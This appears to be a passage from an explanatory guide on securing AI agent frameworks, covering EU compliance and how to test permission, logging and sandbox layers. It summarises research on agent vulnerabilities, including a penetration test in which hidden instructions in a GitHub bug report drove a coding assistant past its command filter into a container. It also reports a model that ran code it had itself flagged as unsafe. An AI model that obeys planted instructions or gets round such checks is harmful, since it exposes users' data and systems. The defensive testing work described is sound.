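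The company would be wise to prepare as if it were a manufacturer, since the requirements are mostly what a good framework should do anyway. By 11 December 2027, it would need secure defaults, a reset option, an opt-out from logging and instructions that explain the risk of each override. If the framework runs every tool without requiring approval, the company would have to explain in its risk assessment why that is secure, which would be difficult for a tool that moves money. If the company is a manufacturer, reporting duties already apply. It should also be ready to give written information to providers of high-risk systems, because it may not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

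A hospital uses the company's framework to build an agent that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. The hospital built the system for its own use, so from 2 December 2027 it has the duties of both provider and deployer. It has to keep logs, assign trained staff to oversee the agent, and make sure a nurse can disregard a ranking or stop the agent.

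If the agent also recommends treatment, it may be a medical device. National Law Review includes medical devices among the products whose AI rules start in August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to products under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own security requirements and are less strict about some devices that a hospital makes for itself. The hospital should determine whether the agent is a medical device before planning around any of these dates. If the hospital sold other hospitals an agent that was not a medical device, it would become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act.

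If a defective ranking injured a patient, the patient could claim against the hospital as the agent's manufacturer, because the Product Liability Directive counts those who make a product for their own use as manufacturers. The patient might also have a claim against the company if it supplied its framework commercially and a defect in the framework caused the injury. If the hospital had used the hobbyist's framework instead, the hobbyist would be exempt and the hospital would be responsible for the defect.

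The company may have to let developers opt out of the framework's logging, but the hospital should not let them do so on the live system. The hospital should turn logging on through a policy file that only its administrators can change, and check that no environment variable or setting in the agent's code can override that file.

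## How to test that a locked layer stays in place

The hospital's check of its logging lock applies only to one version of the framework on one machine. The next release may add a setting that the policy file doesn't control, or a kind of tool that the log doesn't cover, so maintainers and outside reviewers need a test they can repeat.

Reading the documentation isn't enough to confirm that a locked layer stays in place. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found at least one severe weakness in every agent it attacked. OpenClaw had a formal threat model, yet every attack in the study worked against it, partly because the code lagged behind the documented security plans.

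### A procedure in five steps

The tester needs a spare machine, fake customer records and a payment account that moves no real money. A script should replace the model and propose the same tool calls every time, because a real model might refuse to make a call, and a missing check would then look like a working one.

1. **Install the framework with no configuration and record which layers are active.** Use a new account, so that no old settings file or environment variable affects the result. The step fails if a layer that should be on lets through a call it should stop.
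2. **Send one harmless marked call through every kind of tool.** Add a rule that refuses any call containing an invented order number, such as TEST-417, and have each tool look it up. The step fails if any tool returns a result or if the log lacks a refusal.
3. **Remove what each layer depends on.** The step fails if the agent carries out the protected action anyway.
4. **Try to change protected settings, first as the developer and then as the model.** The step fails if a supported setting removes a hard requirement, or if the model changes a setting reserved for the developer.
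5. **Upgrade to the next version and repeat.** The step fails if a call that the old version refused now goes through.

You may find little to record in step 1. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) surveyed agent programs and found that 17% ran tools with no isolation and 40% kept no log of security events. Settings are also unreliable evidence that a layer is working. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and smolagents. In 14 cases the framework silently ignored a user's setting, and in 12 it produced an incomplete or incorrect trace.

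### Marked calls through every tool

In the shop's framework, a local function looks up TEST-417 in the order database, and a shell command prints a test file containing the number. An MCP server searches for a parcel, a hosted tool searches the web, and a sub-agent (an agent that another agent calls as a tool) repeats the database lookup. All five calls only read data, so a read-only mode would not block them. The tester first runs each call without the rule to check that the tool works, because a broken tool returns nothing, just as a blocked call does.

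A hosted tool also passes if the framework refuses to register it because the framework can't apply the rule to it. Running the same test on refunds, with the payment company's test account, would have shown that the shop's callback never ran.

The list of tools should come from the code, because documentation may leave some out. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered several routes to similar capabilities. Of those, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation somewhere in the project, but the count doesn't show whether it worked or covered every route.

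The marked call can also test whether the log exposes secrets. The tester adds a fake password to the call's arguments, then searches the log for it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, found this kind of leak in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use removed secrets from its saved history but missed those inside nested lists. The developers have since fixed the leak.

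### Sixty cases, and a smaller set

A rule that holds in one permission mode may fail in another. In 123 of the 157 projects, Dai and colleagues found an action that one mode checks but another might allow without the same check. They present these as places to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

Suppose the shop's framework has four modes (ask, read-only, automatic review and bypass) and fetches the owner's policy from a service. The service can be working, be down, or send a policthat the framework can't read. With five kinds of tool, that makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cases. The correct result is the same in all 60, because no mode and no missing or unreadable policy should cancel the developer's rule against TEST-417.

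A smaller set of cases can still include every pair of values. There are 20 pairs of tool and mode, 15 of tool and state, and 12 of mode and state, or 47 in all. The set needs at least 20 cases because each case contains only one pair of tool and mode. If the tools are numbered from 0 to 4 and the modes from 0 to 3, the state for each case is the remainder when the sum of its two numbers is divided by three, where 0 means working, 1 means down and 2 means unreadable.

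| Tool | Ask (0) | Read-only (1) | Automatic review (2) | Bypass (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local function (0) | Working | Down | Unreadable | Working |
| Shell (1) | Down | Unreadable | Working | Down |
| MCP (2) | Unreadable | Working | Down | Unreadable |
| Hosted tool (3) | Working | Down | Unreadable | Working |
| Sub-agent (4) | Down | Unreadable | Working | Down |

Every row and column contains all three states, so these 20 cases cover all 47 pairs. If bypass mode drops the rule whenever the service is down, the shell and sub-agent cases reveal it. But the set misses a failure that occurs only for MCP tools in bypass mode while the service is down, because its only case for MCP in bypass mode uses an unreadable policy. The set leaves out 40 of the 60 cases, so it would miss two-thirds of the possible failures that occur in exactly one case.

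NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures depend on three or more. For strong assurance, though, NIST recommends covering every combination of four to six factors. The shop's test has only three factors, so the equivalent is to run all 60 cases.

The 60 cases take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, so the maintainers should run them all before each release. They can run the set of 20 after every code change. The smaller set becomes more useful as they add factors. Adding three operating systems and a choice between new and resumed runs would bring the total to 360 cases, but the minimum needed to cover every pair would still be 20.

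If there is time for only a few more than 20 test cases, the best ones to add are in bypass mode, where a missing rule does the most damage. Ten extra cases cover every combination of tool and service state in that mode.

### Removing what a layer depends on

For step 3, the tester breaks one thing at a time and compares the result with what the maintainers intended.

| What the tester breaks | What the shop's framework should do |
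|---|---|
| The permission check, by making it crash or time out | Refuse refunds |
| The log, by filling the disk | Hold refunds and continue lookups |
| The sandbox, by removing its program or using a kernel that lacks support | Start without the shell tool |
| The policy service, by blocking the connection | Ignore every override |

A locked layer that blocks too much also fails, though less dangerously. If a full disk also stops order lookups, the shop's developer has a reason to remove the log.

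Developers rarely test these situations. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points from code that depends on the model's output in ten agent programs. The projects' own tests tried every outcome at 15 of the 30 points that enforce a policy, but at only 9 of the 51 that recover from errors. The researchers also planted faults in this code, and the tests caught 33.6% of them on average. The rate ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 70.9% for Kimi Code, a coding agent with reusable scripted models and fake servers for testing.

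A maintainer can manually delete the line that calls the permission check, then run the test suite. If every test still passes, the tests would not alert them if a later change removed the line by accident. Dai and colleagues recommend that each high-risk route have a test that fails when someone removes the control.

Automatically generated tests can help, but they miss many bugs. HarnessTester, a tool by Xiong and colleagues that uses a language model to write tests, detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the better of two general-purpose tools detected two. On current versions, it found 88 previously unreported bugs, and developers had confirmed 69 of them.

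### Changing settings as the developer and as the model

The tester takes the developer's role and tries every documented flag, environment variable, configuration file entry and function argument. None of them should remove a hard requirement. The overrides that the maintainers support should work, and each should leave the other layers on.

The tester has the script take the model's place and propose the same changes through every tool that can write a file, run a command or edit settings. The tester restarts the framework before checking the result, because some changes take effect only at startup. The test should include settings from the latest release, since OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings was outdated and the model could change newer ones.

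Testers should make these attempts on a disposable machine, because a shell without a sandbox may be able to change the permission check itself. If it can, the maintainers should say so in their description of the lock.

### After an upgrade

The tester should both upgrade an existing installation and make a fresh one, because old settings may behave differently under new code. Comparing the old and new versions' tool lists shows whether the new release added a route that the test doesn't cover.

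A test suite can pass while checking for the wrong behaviour. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a check on who may send the agent messages through Telegram. The check accepted usernames, which someone else can claim after the owner gives them up. One of OpenClaw's tests required the check to accept a listed username, so the test passed despite the flaw. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they changed the test to require that the username be refused.

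Rerunning old tests after an upgrade wouldn't have caught this flaw, because the behaviour never changed. Somebody who didn't write the check should review each test's expected result. The fix included a tool that replaced usernames in existing settings with permanent account numbers. Without it, the upgrade would have locked out people the owner had approved.

### Penetration tests of two commercial products

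In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues report two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. They also reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026.

The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. Someone who could only file a bug report could hide instructions in it that the assistant read but a human reviewer didn't see. The assistant's filter checked shell commands against lists of permitted and forbidden text patterns, but some permitted commands could start other programs. The testers gained control of the container, from which they could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a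 trusted internal service.

The second product let users build chatbots with their own tools. The testers ran system commands through its Python interpreter and its tool builder. In one case, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still ran it. A debugging page also ran tools without involving the model, so the model's safety training offered no protection there. The container had no limits on outgoing connections, and files from one session remained available in others.

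The products' developers had relied on user approval, pattern matching and existing cloud security. Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls instead:

- sandboxing, with few privileges and outgoing connections only to approved destinations;
- access control that considers the user, the data and the task for each call;
- checks on what enters and leaves the agent, to catch hidden instructions and secrets;
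- logs of the agent's internal steps as well as its effects on the machine.

Checks on incoming text are a weak choice for a hard requirement. Unlike sandboxing and access control, they depend partly on spotting an attack, so they could fail in the same way as the pattern matching that the team defeated.

The findings suggest two more tests. In the first, the tester leaves a marked file in one session and searches for it from another. In the second, the tester has a tool try to contact a test server that isn't on the approved list. The debugging page is also a reason to test routes that bypass the model.

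Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The OpenClaw review doesn't show whether those two have improved, since it concerns a different program. It does find that OpenClaw's permissions apply at several levels, and that a user may write a valid rule that doesn't do what they meant. An automatic audit can miss this problem.

### How often permission and isolation code fails

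Several studies count defects, but they use different kinds of records. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) classified bugs in three coding agents by cause.

| Source | What it counted | Failures related to permissions or isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 security advisories for OpenClaw | 77 in the rules for commands, 69 in the code that passes calls to tools, 39 in the container boundary |
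| *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* | About 3,900 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | 160 (4.1%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks | No separate count |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | 290 reports of agents misusing files | 147 in which a guardrail failed |

The 4.1% doesn't show that permission code is reliable. Most bug reports start with something a user notices, and crashes or error messages made up 54% of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied. A skipped permission check causes no error, so it may never be reported. The 160 bugs also include permissions that were too strict. An advisory list has the opposite bias because it contains only security flaws, and OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted many researchers.

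The OpenClaw advisories are more useful for deciding where to test. Thirteen of them had the same cause as the Telegram flaw, because the developers of each messaging connection had written their own identity check. The maintainers should send the same marked message through every connection.

### What tests cannot show

The maintainers' own tests can't show whether developers later patch the layer out. To find out, the maintainers could ask users for permission to collect a hash of the installed permission check, which would reveal altered copies, and search public code for programs that replace the function. Suppose 20% of participating deployments used the override before the lock, and 5% run an altered copy afterwards. Then about a quarter of those who wanted the layer off have patched it out, not the half assumed in the cost comparison. The true share may be higher, because people who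 patch the code may decline to take part or send a false hash. The count also misses anyone who has left the framework.

A passing test also doesn't show that the layer prevents harm in real use. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 52 reports involved a filter that judged a command by its text and missed what the command would do. Public reports rarely mention the accidents a layer prevented, so the maintainers would need to know, for each refund request, whether the check ran, what it decided and whether the request later proved fraudulent. They would also need to count the honest requests it refused.

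One shop can't supply enough data, because at the 1% yearly risk from the cost comparison it would wait about a century for one incident. Suppose 2,000 shops running without payment approval agree to a trial, and the maintainers lock approval on, with the exemption for small refunds, in a randomly chosen half. At the rates given earlier, the unlocked half would have about ten incidents a year and the locked half about two. If the lock had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. With only 200 shops, the maintainers would expect about one incident a year in total and would learn almost nothing.
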